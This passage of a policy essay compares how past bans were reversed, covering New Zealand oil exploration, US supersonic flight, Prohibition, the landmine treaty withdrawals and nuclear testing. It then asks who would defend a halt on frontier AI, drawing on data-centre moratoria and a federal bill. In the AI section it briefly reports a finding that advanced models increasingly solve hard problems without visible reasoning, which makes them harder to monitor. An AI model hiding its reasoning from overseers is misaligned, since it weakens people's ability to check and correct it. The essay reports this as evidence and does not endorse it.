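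Investors came back cautiously after New Zealand reversed its exploration ban. The government took almost a year to grant the first offshore petroleum permit, as Reuters' *New Zealand grants first offshore petroleum permit since reversing exploration ban* (2026) reported on 29 July. The 12-year permit went to EnZed Energy, which will begin by studying existing seismic data, according to Baird Maritime's *New Zealand greenlights offshore exploration first after reversing ban*. A desk study costs far less than a well, so the permit gives EnZed a fairly cheap chance to drill later if the politics and geology look good.

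Sunda Energy, another newcomer, applied to explore 645 square kilometres off northern Taranaki. The area includes a known gas discovery, and Sunda proposed reprocessing old seismic surveys, according to the New Zealand Government's *New entrant seeks to expand exploration portfolio* (2026). In April the company had also agreed to buy several producing fields, subject to the minister's consent. Offshore Engineer's *Sunda Energy Gains Exclusive Status for New Zealand Offshore Permit Bid* (2026) reported that its offshore bid moved to an exclusive phase in October.

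These plans depend on knowledge that survives a ban. Seismic surveys are written records, and geologists can often learn more from them today than when the data was new. Offshore drilling rigs move between countries, so the global fleet was still there after New Zealand stopped issuing permits. The newcomers could also hire experienced people, and Energy Resources Aotearoa's *First exploration approval advances gas rebuild* (2026) describes EnZed's leaders as experienced figures in the sector.

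The association, which represents the energy industry, also says the ban "caused lasting damage". It has an interest in saying so, and the ban was not the only cause. Hulbert and Seo, in *New Zealand Exploration Comeback*, attribute the fall in activity to the 2014 oil price crash, the 2018 law and Covid-19. In March 2018, a month before Ardern announced the ban, Shell agreed to sell its New Zealand business.

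New Zealand's proven and probable gas reserves fell by 23% in a year, to 731 petajoules at the start of 2026, according to Business Today's *New Zealand Reopens Offshore Energy Hunt With First Petroleum Permit* (2026). Supporters of exploration cite this as a reason to hurry. But an offshore field usually takes many years to find and develop, so most of the gas that companies might have found under permits from 2019 or 2020 would probably not have reached customers yet. The ban may reduce supply more in the 2030s than it has so far.

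Investors also had to consider that the ban might return. The opposition Labour Party promised to reinstate it if it won the November 2026 election, but to honour existing permits. That gave companies a reason to apply before the vote, and seven had done so by late July. Some of the early interest may therefore reflect the election date more than confidence in New Zealand gas.

Labour did not win the 2026 election. The governing parties took 65 of the 130 seats, and the left had no path to power (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needed the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office (Reuters, *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). The immediate threat to exploration has probably receded, but New Zealand votes every three years, so EnZed's permit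 will have to last through several more elections.

### Supersonic flight over the United States

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in 1973, because people on the ground objected to sonic booms. It had no end date. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it within 180 days and replace it with noise limits.

The 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land had little American industry to weaken, because Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde, the British-French airliner, in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect. They could expect the ban because the Federal Aviation Administration had proposed it in 1970, but Concorde's running costs would have worried them anyway. British Airways and Air France flew Concorde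 across the Atlantic until 2003, and no manufacturer built a successor for the ocean routes that remained legal.

The main commercial pressure for repeal came from Boom Supersonic, founded in 2014. Boom planned an airliner that could earn money over oceans, so it could attract investors while the ban was in force. In January 2025 its small test aircraft, flying under a special permit, broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. The method works only at certain speeds and altitudes, but it gave the company a strong argument for regulating noise instead of speed.

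Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument helps explain why Boeing did not lead the campaign for repeal. After 50 years of the ban, Boeing had no supersonic airliner ready to fly, and repeal would have helped its competitors as much as itself. Boom, by contrast, had already spent money on an aircraft that would be worth more if the ban ended. A new entrant can therefore become a powerful opponent of an old ban if the ban leaves it enough legal business to get started.

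Boom still found that part of the old supply chain was missing. Rolls-Royce stopped working on the airliner's engine in 2022, and the other large engine makers did not want the job. Boom decided to develop an engine with smaller partners, which gave it a second very difficult project alongside the airliner. In December 2025 it said it would also sell a version of the engine's core as a power turbine for data centres, which could bring in money long before any passenger flight.

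Many of the necessary skills had survived because air forces continued to fly supersonic aircraft, and Boom could recruit engineers who had worked on them. But it could not hire a team that had recently designed and certified a supersonic airliner, because the last such team had finished its work in the 1970s.

### Comparing the four bans

| Ban | Years in force | What remained | Who pressed for a return |
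|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Since 2011 | Reactors under demolition | Some politicians, but not the operators |
| Belgian nuclear power | 22 | Two reactors with extended lives, others closed or closing | Governing parties, but not the operator |
| New Zealand offshore exploration | 7 | Producing fields, seismic data, a trade association | The trade association and governing parties |
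| US supersonic flight over land | 52 | Military aircraft and engineers, but no airliner | A start-up |

In these cases, the length of a ban mattered less than whether some company owned something that would become more valuable after repeal. New Zealand's gas producers did, and so did Boom, which was eager to bring back supersonic flight even though that ban was by far the longest. Germany's operators, who owned plants that they were paying to take apart, lost interest within about a decade.

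Whether an industry could restart depended heavily on the scope of the ban. New Zealand allowed production to continue, and the United States allowed supersonic flight over the sea, so companies could earn or raise money while they campaigned against the bans. The nuclear laws set a closing date for each plant and left owners with no similar business in which to use the specialised equipment.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and governments chose the terms of these bans for reasons that also affected whether the industries survived. New Zealand, for example, may have exempted existing permits because its gas industry was too important to close. A weaker industry might have received a harsher ban and struggled more to recover, even if the ban had done little of the damage.

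## When have money or national security overturned a ban?

Governments can overturn a ban when enough money or security is at stake, even if its defenders are numerous and well organised. The US Congress moved to end alcohol prohibition in 1933, after the Depression had cut federal revenue by more than a third. Five countries that border Russia, including Finland, left the treaty against landmines in 2025 and 2026, even though the campaign for the treaty had won the Nobel Peace Prize. But the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, although nuclear weapons surely matter as much to its security as landmines do to Finland's.

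A government short of tax revenue pushed to end Prohibition, and states worried about invasion left the landmine treaty. The restrained industries did not lead either reversal. Thirteen years without legal sales had closed most breweries, and the treaty had ended landmine production in the countries that later left it. A ban can therefore weaken an industry and still be overturned because of pressure from others.

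### Alcohol taxes and the income tax

National prohibition of alcohol took effect in January 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. For several decades before the First World War, liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue, according to Boudreaux and Pritchard in *The Price of Prohibition*. They argue that Congress could afford to give up this money only because the modern income tax, which began in 1913, could replace it.

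The timing fits their argument well. Income tax receipts rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918. In October 1917, Congress passed the law responsible for most of the 1918 increase, and two months later it proposed the Prohibition amendment.

The Depression then shrank the replacement:

| Year | Income tax receipts | All federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 2,411 | 4,058 |
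| 1931 | 2,040 | 3,416 |
| 1932 | 1,292 | 2,352 |
| 1933 | 962 | 2,573 |

(Millions of dollars at 1930 prices.)

Income tax receipts fell by 60% in three years, which made the alcohol taxes lost to Prohibition much harder to ignore. The Democratic Party's 1932 platform called for repeal partly "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". Jouett Shouse, president of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, predicted at least a billion dollars in extra taxes. Federal liquor taxes fell short of that, raising less than $700 million a year through 1937, but they grew from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% in 1936.

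### How repeal was won

Much of the organised pressure to repeal Prohibition came from outside the liquor trade. Rich industrialists, including Pierre and Irénée du Pont, hoped that liquor taxes would replace part of the income tax. So did trade union leaders, some of whose members earned enough to pay it. Repeal helped the unions more than the du Ponts, because from 1934 effective income tax rates fell for taxpayers with incomes of $20,000 or less, but not for the richest.

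In 1929 Pauline Sabin, who had earlier links to the temperance movement, founded a women's organisation to repeal Prohibition. By 1931 it had three times as many members as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had at its peak, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*. The temperance union was one of the main groups behind Prohibition, so the ban's defenders had lost their advantage in numbers. Some bootleggers had grown rich from the ban, but they could hardly lobby for it in public.

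Repealing Prohibition required approval by two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so any 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it. Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933 and sent it to specially elected state conventions rather than state legislatures, where the temperance lobby had influence. The 36th state ratified it that December.

A rule requiring a three-quarters vote for repeal has protected the whaling moratorium for over 40 years. Prohibition was repealed despite a similar rule, probably because the Depression hit every American state at once and legal alcohol offered all of them tax revenue. Most governments that oppose whaling have no whalers and would earn nothing from repeal, so it is hard to imagine a crisis that would change all their votes together.

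### Revenue or public opinion?

Historians have usually explained the repeal of Prohibition as the result of Americans coming to see it as a failure. Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that unpopular laws often stay on the books. If public anger had been the only problem, Congress could have stopped paying for enforcement, much as some states ignored their old laws against adultery. But Congress could not openly tax a trade that the Constitution prohibited, so anyone who wanted the revenue needed repeal. They quote a leader of the repeal effort in the House, who said in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years".

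That is only one politician's guess, and some of the figures are evidence against the revenue explanation. Sabin started organising in 1929, and income tax receipts rose by 6% in 1930, so the movement began before the government ran short of money. Congress also had other ways to raise revenue. Federal receipts from everything except income tax rose by about $550 million between 1932 and 1933, and liquor taxes can explain only around $50 million of this.

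The comparison with forgotten adultery laws is weak too, because federal agents were still enforcing Prohibition by raiding bars and sending people to prison. Voters who objected to this had a reason to want repeal even if they never thought about taxes.

*Repeal*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on Prohibition, combines the two explanations. By the late 1920s, more and more Americans thought the ban could not work, but it took the Depression to make politicians act. This account fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, because the need for revenue explains why repeal came in 1933 and not several years later, and public opinion explains how it won majorities in 36 states.

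### How quickly brewing returned

Congress legalised beer in the spring of 1933, months before full repeal, through the Cullen-Harrison Act, which The Mob Museum's *How Prohibition changed beer* describes. Output recovered almost completely within four years. American brewers made 60.8 million barrels in 1917 and 2.8 million in 1932, when they could sell only beer with almost no alcohol. They made 37.7 million barrels in 1934 and 58.7 million in 1937, according to Ohio State University's *Production of Malt Beverages in the U.S.*

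The recovery included far fewer breweries than had operated before Prohibition. The country had 1,345 in 1915, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What caused the death of American brewing*, and 756 resumed work after repeal, according to All About Beer's *How Homebrewers Changed the Whole Brewing Industry—Forever*.

Prohibition caused only part of that loss. The number of breweries had fallen by about 2% a year from 3,286 in 1870 until 1915, partly because refrigerated rail cars let big brewers sell over longer distances. At that rate, about 920 would have remained in 1934. By this rough estimate, the earlier trend explains about 70% of the fall to 756, and Prohibition the rest. The ban's true share may be larger, because some states had banned alcohol before 1915, which added to the earlier decline.

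Beer came back quickly mainly because people still wanted it. Many had kept drinking illegally, so brewers, unlike Japan's whalers today, did not have to rebuild a market. Some companies had also kept their plants open by making other products. Those that made near beer often brewed ordinary beer and then removed the alcohol, which kept their staff in practice.

The large brewers that survived Prohibition gained from the new rules. Before Prohibition, brewers owned many saloons, so a company that shipped beer to a new city might find nowhere to sell it. *Brewing Success in a Drought* explains that governments regulated distribution after repeal and that brewery-owned saloons did not return. Many small brewers soon closed again, and only 407 breweries were left by 1950, according to the Brookston Beer Bulletin.

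### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, and they can kill civilians decades after a war. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave that year's Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and its coordinator, Jody Williams. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the committee credited them with turning a ban into "a feasible reality".

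By 2025 the treaty had 166 members, and 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the campaign's yearly report. The treaty's supporters also had far more money than the whaling moratorium's. Foreign donors gave $761 million in 2024 for clearing mines, helping victims and related work, and about $510 million (67%) of that went through international non-governmental organisations. Donors would probably have paid for much of this work without a ban, and not every group that clears mines lobbies for the treaty. Still, few bans have had defenders with so many staff and such large budgets.

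In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban treaty. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in a ministry statement that restricting only Estonia's weapons would put it at a disadvantage, since Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines widely in Ukraine.

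Parliaments voted by wide margins to leave the landmine ban treaty. Lithuania's voted 107 to none, with three abstentions, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Estonia's followed in June, after Latvia's, according to AFP's *Estonian MPs vote to leave landmark anti-mine treaty* (2025). Finland's voted 157 to 18, or 90% in favour, according to SpaceWar, so the measure would have passed even if it had needed a three-quarters majority.

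The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five countries had supported the treaty at the United Nations until shortly before they left.

Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, or about €100 each. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland expects to sign contracts by late 2027 and start production in 2028. Restarting should be fairly easy, because mines are simpler than reactors or airliners. Finland joined the treaty banning mines only in 2012 and kept more than 12,000 for training and research, so its engineers always had some contact with them. Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants Poland to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report.

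### Why the campaigners lost there and held elsewhere

Campaigners opposed the withdrawals with a petition of over 80,000 signatures from across Europe and an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. At least 22 member governments expressed concern. Wareham and Lodenius argued in *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) that leaving would endanger civilians without making any country safer.

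They had some support from the armed forces. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that modern weapons could do the mines' job better, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not see the mines as "a critical and necessary capability".

A few months later, the politicians decided otherwise. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study of Finland's decision published by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to new judgements about Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political changes in Finland and the United States. Some governments may have wanted to show resolve as much as to obtain the mines. Finland's defence minister said the quick exit "sends a strong signal", while the *Statement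 by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat.

The campaign was also weak in Finland and Lithuania. Most of its money came from large donors such as the United States and Germany and paid for work in countries such as Ukraine, Iraq and Yemen. Few Finnish or Lithuanian voters had jobs that depended on the treaty or lived near a minefield. For them, the treaty mainly protected people in other countries and might weaken their own country's defence.

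Leaving the treaty was also easy. A member that is not at war can withdraw on six months' notice without the others' consent. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret", and five Latin American and Pacific countries complained that this was too weak, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Ukraine could not legally withdraw during the war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected the suspension.

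Norway also borders Russia, yet it was among the governments that objected to the withdrawals. It had less to fear from Russia because its border is much shorter than Finland's 1,340 kilometres. It had also hosted the talks that produced the treaty's text, so leaving would have done more damage to its reputation.

Most other members had no comparable threat to respond to, and leaving would have brought them criticism for little benefit. Lebanon has joined since the 2025 count, and the treaty now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty has lost about 3% of its members, but those that left are among the most likely to fight a war in which mines would be useful. The United States, which never joined, also loosened its limits on mines in December 2025.

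In October 2026, campaigners were still lobbying against mine purchases by Finland and Poland, which had left the ban. They wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials and foreign ministers, as Perttula (2026) reported in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*.

### The halt to US nuclear tests

The US halt to nuclear test explosions has much weaker legal protection than Prohibition or the landmine treaty had. After the last test in September 1992, Congress imposed a nine-month pause, which President Bill Clinton later extended. Clinton signed the test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The 1992 law allowed testing to resume after September 1996 if another country tested, which India and Pakistan did in 1998. Since then, the halt has depended mostly on each president's decision to continue it.

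The ban restrained the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, whose scientists had used tests to check their designs. The Clinton administration gave them a new task, stockpile stewardship, which meant keeping old weapons reliable without exploding them. The laboratories received supercomputers to simulate explosions, powerful X-ray machines and, at Livermore, a giant laser. The administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme. Laboratory directors would also report every year on whether the country needed to test again.

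The programme gave the laboratories fewer reasons to fight the halt. A laboratory that receives as much for stewardship as it would for testing gains no money if testing resumes, and it might lose some if Congress then decides that the simulations are unnecessary. Its scientists may still want tests for professional reasons, but they have work, colleagues and new machines in the meantime.

The money did not make the laboratories advocates of a permanent ban, but it did reduce their opposition. Lower opposition mattered because senators would have found it hard to overrule scientists who said the weapons might not work. The laboratories' directors still gave guarded testimony to the Senate in 1999, and the treaty's opponents used it. The programme also could not preserve every skill, since the designers who had worked on real tests have been retiring for decades, as MacKenzie and Spinardi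 expected.

The halt in nuclear testing also suits American security interests better than a landmine ban suits Finland's. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than China, so it has more data for its simulations. The experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. An American president can therefore defend the halt on military grounds alone.

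### Trump's instruction on testing

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of rival powers and assigned them to the Department of War. The order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people feared a return to explosive tests, and others thought Trump meant missile tests. Statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order.

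The United States does not appear to have carried out a nuclear explosion since the instruction. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground space muffles the shock. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing nuclear weapons.

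Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was also seeking an agreement with China for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Better detection and visits could support the halt by showing that China is not testing. They could also help end it, because proof of a Chinese test would give supporters of American testing the kind of visible outside threat that Russia gave the landmine treaty's opponents.

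### Stakes that do not fade

An industry usually weakens during a ban, but a treasury's need for money and an army's fear of invasion do not fade. In the earlier invented example, the industry would at first pay 100 a year to end the ban, and that amount falls by 15% a year. The defenders would at first pay 60 a year to keep it, and that amount rises by 5% a year. After 20 years the industry would pay about 4 and the defenders about 159, so a crisis would have to make repeal about 41 times as valuable to the industry before it could outbid them. If a treasury or army wanted repeal and its stake had stayed at 100, a rise of about 60% would be enough.

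Whether a government believes that ending a ban would raise money or improve security matters more than the size of the stakes. Congress could expect new revenue within months of legalizing alcohol. Finland's government expected mines to strengthen its border even if Russia objected. A nuclear test might leave the United States worse off, because its rivals would probably test too. Whaling offers so little money or security that neither argument is likely to end the ban on it.

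How members can leave a ban also affects how much of it survives a crisis. No American state could leave the Eighteenth Amendment, so its opponents had to repeal it for the whole country, and they succeeded. Landmine treaty members could leave individually, so five did so easily, but the ban stayed in force for the rest. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission had a similar result. Easy exit may protect a ban when a few members face unusual pressure, but it works badly if the ban is useful only when rivals also obey it.

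Compensation works only if it reaches whoever would otherwise end the ban. Payments to brewers in 1920 might have reduced their opposition, but in 1932 they would only have added to the Treasury's costs. Stockpile stewardship paid the laboratories and gave the government much of what it had wanted from tests, which was confidence that its weapons would work. Europe's armies also had substitutes for mines, as their commanders said, but by 2025 their governments no longer thought the substitutes were enough.

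## Who would defend a halt on frontier AI?

A halt on frontier AI is an agreed or legislated stop to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. It would probably begin with plenty of public sympathy but few defenders whose income depended on it. The most widespread opposition to AI in the United States is to data centres, mostly over their use of water, electricity and land. An inspection agency might defend the halt more dependably, but governments would have to create it first.

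### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause on AI could become indefinite. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would adopt open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

Barnett described three ways governments could halt advanced AI. They could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could adopt a short pause and then extend it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear shutdown in 2011 turned into a phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody managed to build it. Barnett's example of this was American nuclear power, where new plants stayed legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

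Barnett also pointed to nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union broke the pause in 1961, so it did not become permanent on its own. Governments had to negotiate again, and the treaty the three countries signed in 1963 banned all tests except those underground, which left the weapons laboratories a legal way to keep working. Barnett acknowledged that other pauses ended fairly quickly, including scientists' voluntary halt to some genetic engineering in 1974.

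Barnett expected an AI pause to be hard to end because nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe. Waiting could also make a restart more alarming, because chips would keep improving and companies could train far more powerful systems as soon as the pause ended. Researchers call this problem compute overhang. People with other aims, such as protecting their jobs, might also take over the cause and keep the pause going.

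In *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, David Manheim, who supports a moratorium, accepts that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade but doubts that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. The whaling moratorium suggests that people may never agree, since many governments now oppose hunting even plentiful whales.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected any pause to be temporary for a different reason. As training becomes cheaper, people may eventually be able to build advanced AI on a laptop, and governments would not want to police every laptop. But he was not completely reassured, because California has in effect stopped housebuilding without becoming a police state.

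The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a newer version of the warning in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once very capable systems exist. But he warns that a pause may become permanent, especially if it comes from a broad political movement against AI rather than officials with a narrow technical purpose. The people in charge might also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors might feel the same. Haggstrom, a critic of the paper, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing ahead.

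### Who might defend it

Barnett and Bostrom both expect a halt's defenders to include people who care little about AI safety. The table sets out the main candidates.

| Group | Present work | Likely effect of a halt on its income | Would it outlive the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety campaigners | Protests and lobbying | Could rise or fall with donors' interest | Probably |
| Unions and creative workers | Bargaining over jobs and the use of AI | Small, if existing AI stays legal | Yes |
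| Residents near data centres | Opposing local projects | Small | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Testing new models | Less testing, perhaps more inspection | Probably |
| Government AI institutes | Testing models and advising ministers | Depends on government budgets | Probably |
| Verification body | Does not exist yet | Would depend on the halt | Only with a new task |

Several groups that campaign for a data-centre moratorium have many other causes. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* lists Demand Progress, People Power United and Democracy for America Advocacy Fund among them. These groups would survive the end of a halt, so they have no financial need to prolong it, but they could also turn to their other causes while it was still in force. Specialist campaigners such as Holly Elmore, who led protests outside Meta's San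 Francisco office in 2023, would have more reason to keep defending it.

Creative workers may gain less from a halt than they hope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal for a halt, would keep current AI applications available, so illustrators who are losing work to today's image generators would continue to lose it. Screenwriters won a more direct remedy in 2023, when a 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America secured limits on how studios use AI.

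Construction workers could lose jobs if a halt reduced the demand for data centres, so unions may disagree with each other.

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies to keep building models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. A complete halt would leave METR with fewer new systems to test. Like the Seabed Authority's staff, evaluators might do better under closely regulated development than under a ban, unless governments hired them to check that everyone had stopped.

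Government institutes can supply evidence for a halt but can't easily campaign for one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A finding like that could persuade ministers to keep a halt, but the institute's staff work for those ministers and would find it hard to oppose a decision to lift it.

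A verification body would have the most direct stake in keeping the halt. Under the 2025 proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations used in each training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. If the body were as large as the nuclear test-ban commission, it would employ hundreds of people. Most of those jobs, and the body's mandate, would depend on the halt.

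But the staff might not want the halt to last forever. If governments later allowed some training under inspection, the same people could inspect it and might have more work than they did during the halt. They also could not defend the halt in its first months, while governments were still hiring them.

### What the data-centre moratoria show

Americans are already trying moratoria on the data centres that AI companies need. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more while officials write new rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests were waiting in the state's grid queue in May, according to the law firm Linklaters.

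Counts of local data center moratoriums and bans vary widely. S&P Global cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's July count of 54 local moratoriums. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, including three that had enacted permanent bans, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The Information's headline, *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, gives a much higher figure.

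Most opponents of data centres have local reasons. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Half of those who opposed data centres mentioned resource use, especially water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. Public First (2026) found that a pause was popular, but that people focused on resources and costs when they had to choose.

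A company may be able to buy off some of this opposition. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. About 83% of the 3,200 respondents were non-supporters. If half of them accepted the rebate, support would rise from about 17% to nearly 60%. The project estimates that paying everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

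People may answer differently when the offer is real, but these answers suggest that most opponents do not think data centres threaten humanity. A halt on training would also leave many of their complaints unresolved, because companies could keep building data centres to run existing models.

### Extended, and once lifted

Many local governments have extended their data center moratoria. Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11–0 to continue its pause through October 2027 (LEX 18, *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027*, 2026). Bulloch County, Georgia, voted 3–0 on 1 December to add six months (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026). In Mendocino County, California, supervisors extended the pause to 2028 and added a 3-megawatt exception, which the only opponent called "not fully developed" (Coryell, *Mendocino County supervisors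 extend data center moratorium to 2028*, 2026).

This resembles Barnett's second route, but the reasons are often mundane. Lake County, Florida, wanted more time to write its rules (WFTV, *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027*, 2026). Cherokee County, Georgia, more than doubled the length of its pause and still had no dedicated ordinance (WSB-TV, *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote*, 2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, was mainly waiting for the state to act (WSOC-TV, *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments*, 2026). So a pause can outlast its term because officials have not finished the work it was meant to allow. An AI halt that depended on new safety tests could easily run late in the same way.

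These councils may also find it convenient to keep studying a project that voters dislike. News reports of extensions can't show how often pauses lapse, because lapses are less likely to be reported. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counts moratoria more broadly, though it includes those on solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. Of the 198 that had taken effect by April 2026, 148 were still in force and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. Most run for six to 12 months and many were new, so it is too early to say that three-quarters survive.

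Hill County, Texas, lifted its data centre moratorium after two weeks. A developer had sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on its project, and that the county had no legal authority to impose the pause. The commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw the moratorium to protect taxpayers and replaced it with a checklist for developers, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The county's leaders had not changed their minds about data centres, so local support was not enough to keep a ban that might not survive in court.

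### The bill in Congress

A federal bill announced in March 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combines the local complaints with fears about AI itself. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders' office presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, but they could still train models in the ones they have.

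The moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would have no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres would need local consent and would have to create union jobs. They could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.

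That makes seven conditions, and each gives a different group a reason to object to lifting the moratorium. Suppose each had an 80% chance of becoming law within five years, independently of the others. The chance of all seven would be only about 21%:

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

Congress might pass them together, which would improve the odds. A later Congress could also ignore the conditions and repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators could block the repeal. The same rule makes the moratorium hard to adopt.

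Support for the bill seems to be growing. After the Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, a group of current and incoming members called for it to pass. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted the event and that Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy prices, pollution and the grid. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a data-centre moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

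Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that AI safety advocates should be wary of allies such as people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. Nearly all of these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so Leicht expects the safety advocates to lose when the coalition has to compromise. They might get a pause on construction but not the restrictions on secret AI development inside companies.

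Leicht thinks such a compromise would be worse than no pause. If only the United States stopped, money, chips and researchers could move to another country, where American voters would have no influence. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time and that other countries could combine the chips they already have. An enforceable treaty would solve this, but politicians facing an election might pass the easy domestic part and postpone the treaty.

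Leicht also predicted that moderates would reject an idea from the populist left and right. Hawley's call and the Democrats' gains make the bill look less marginal than it did in spring, but its named supporters are still mostly from the outer wings of their parties. Leicht's point about priorities has held up better, since residents and environmental groups can get what they want without any limit on training.

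### Would AI companies defend a halt?

A halt could protect the leading AI companies by stopping others from catching up, depending on what the rule limited. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival's scores 80. If the rule forbids anything above 100, the rival can catch up while the leader can't move ahead. If the rule holds every company at its current level, the leader keeps its advantage and has a reason to defend the halt.

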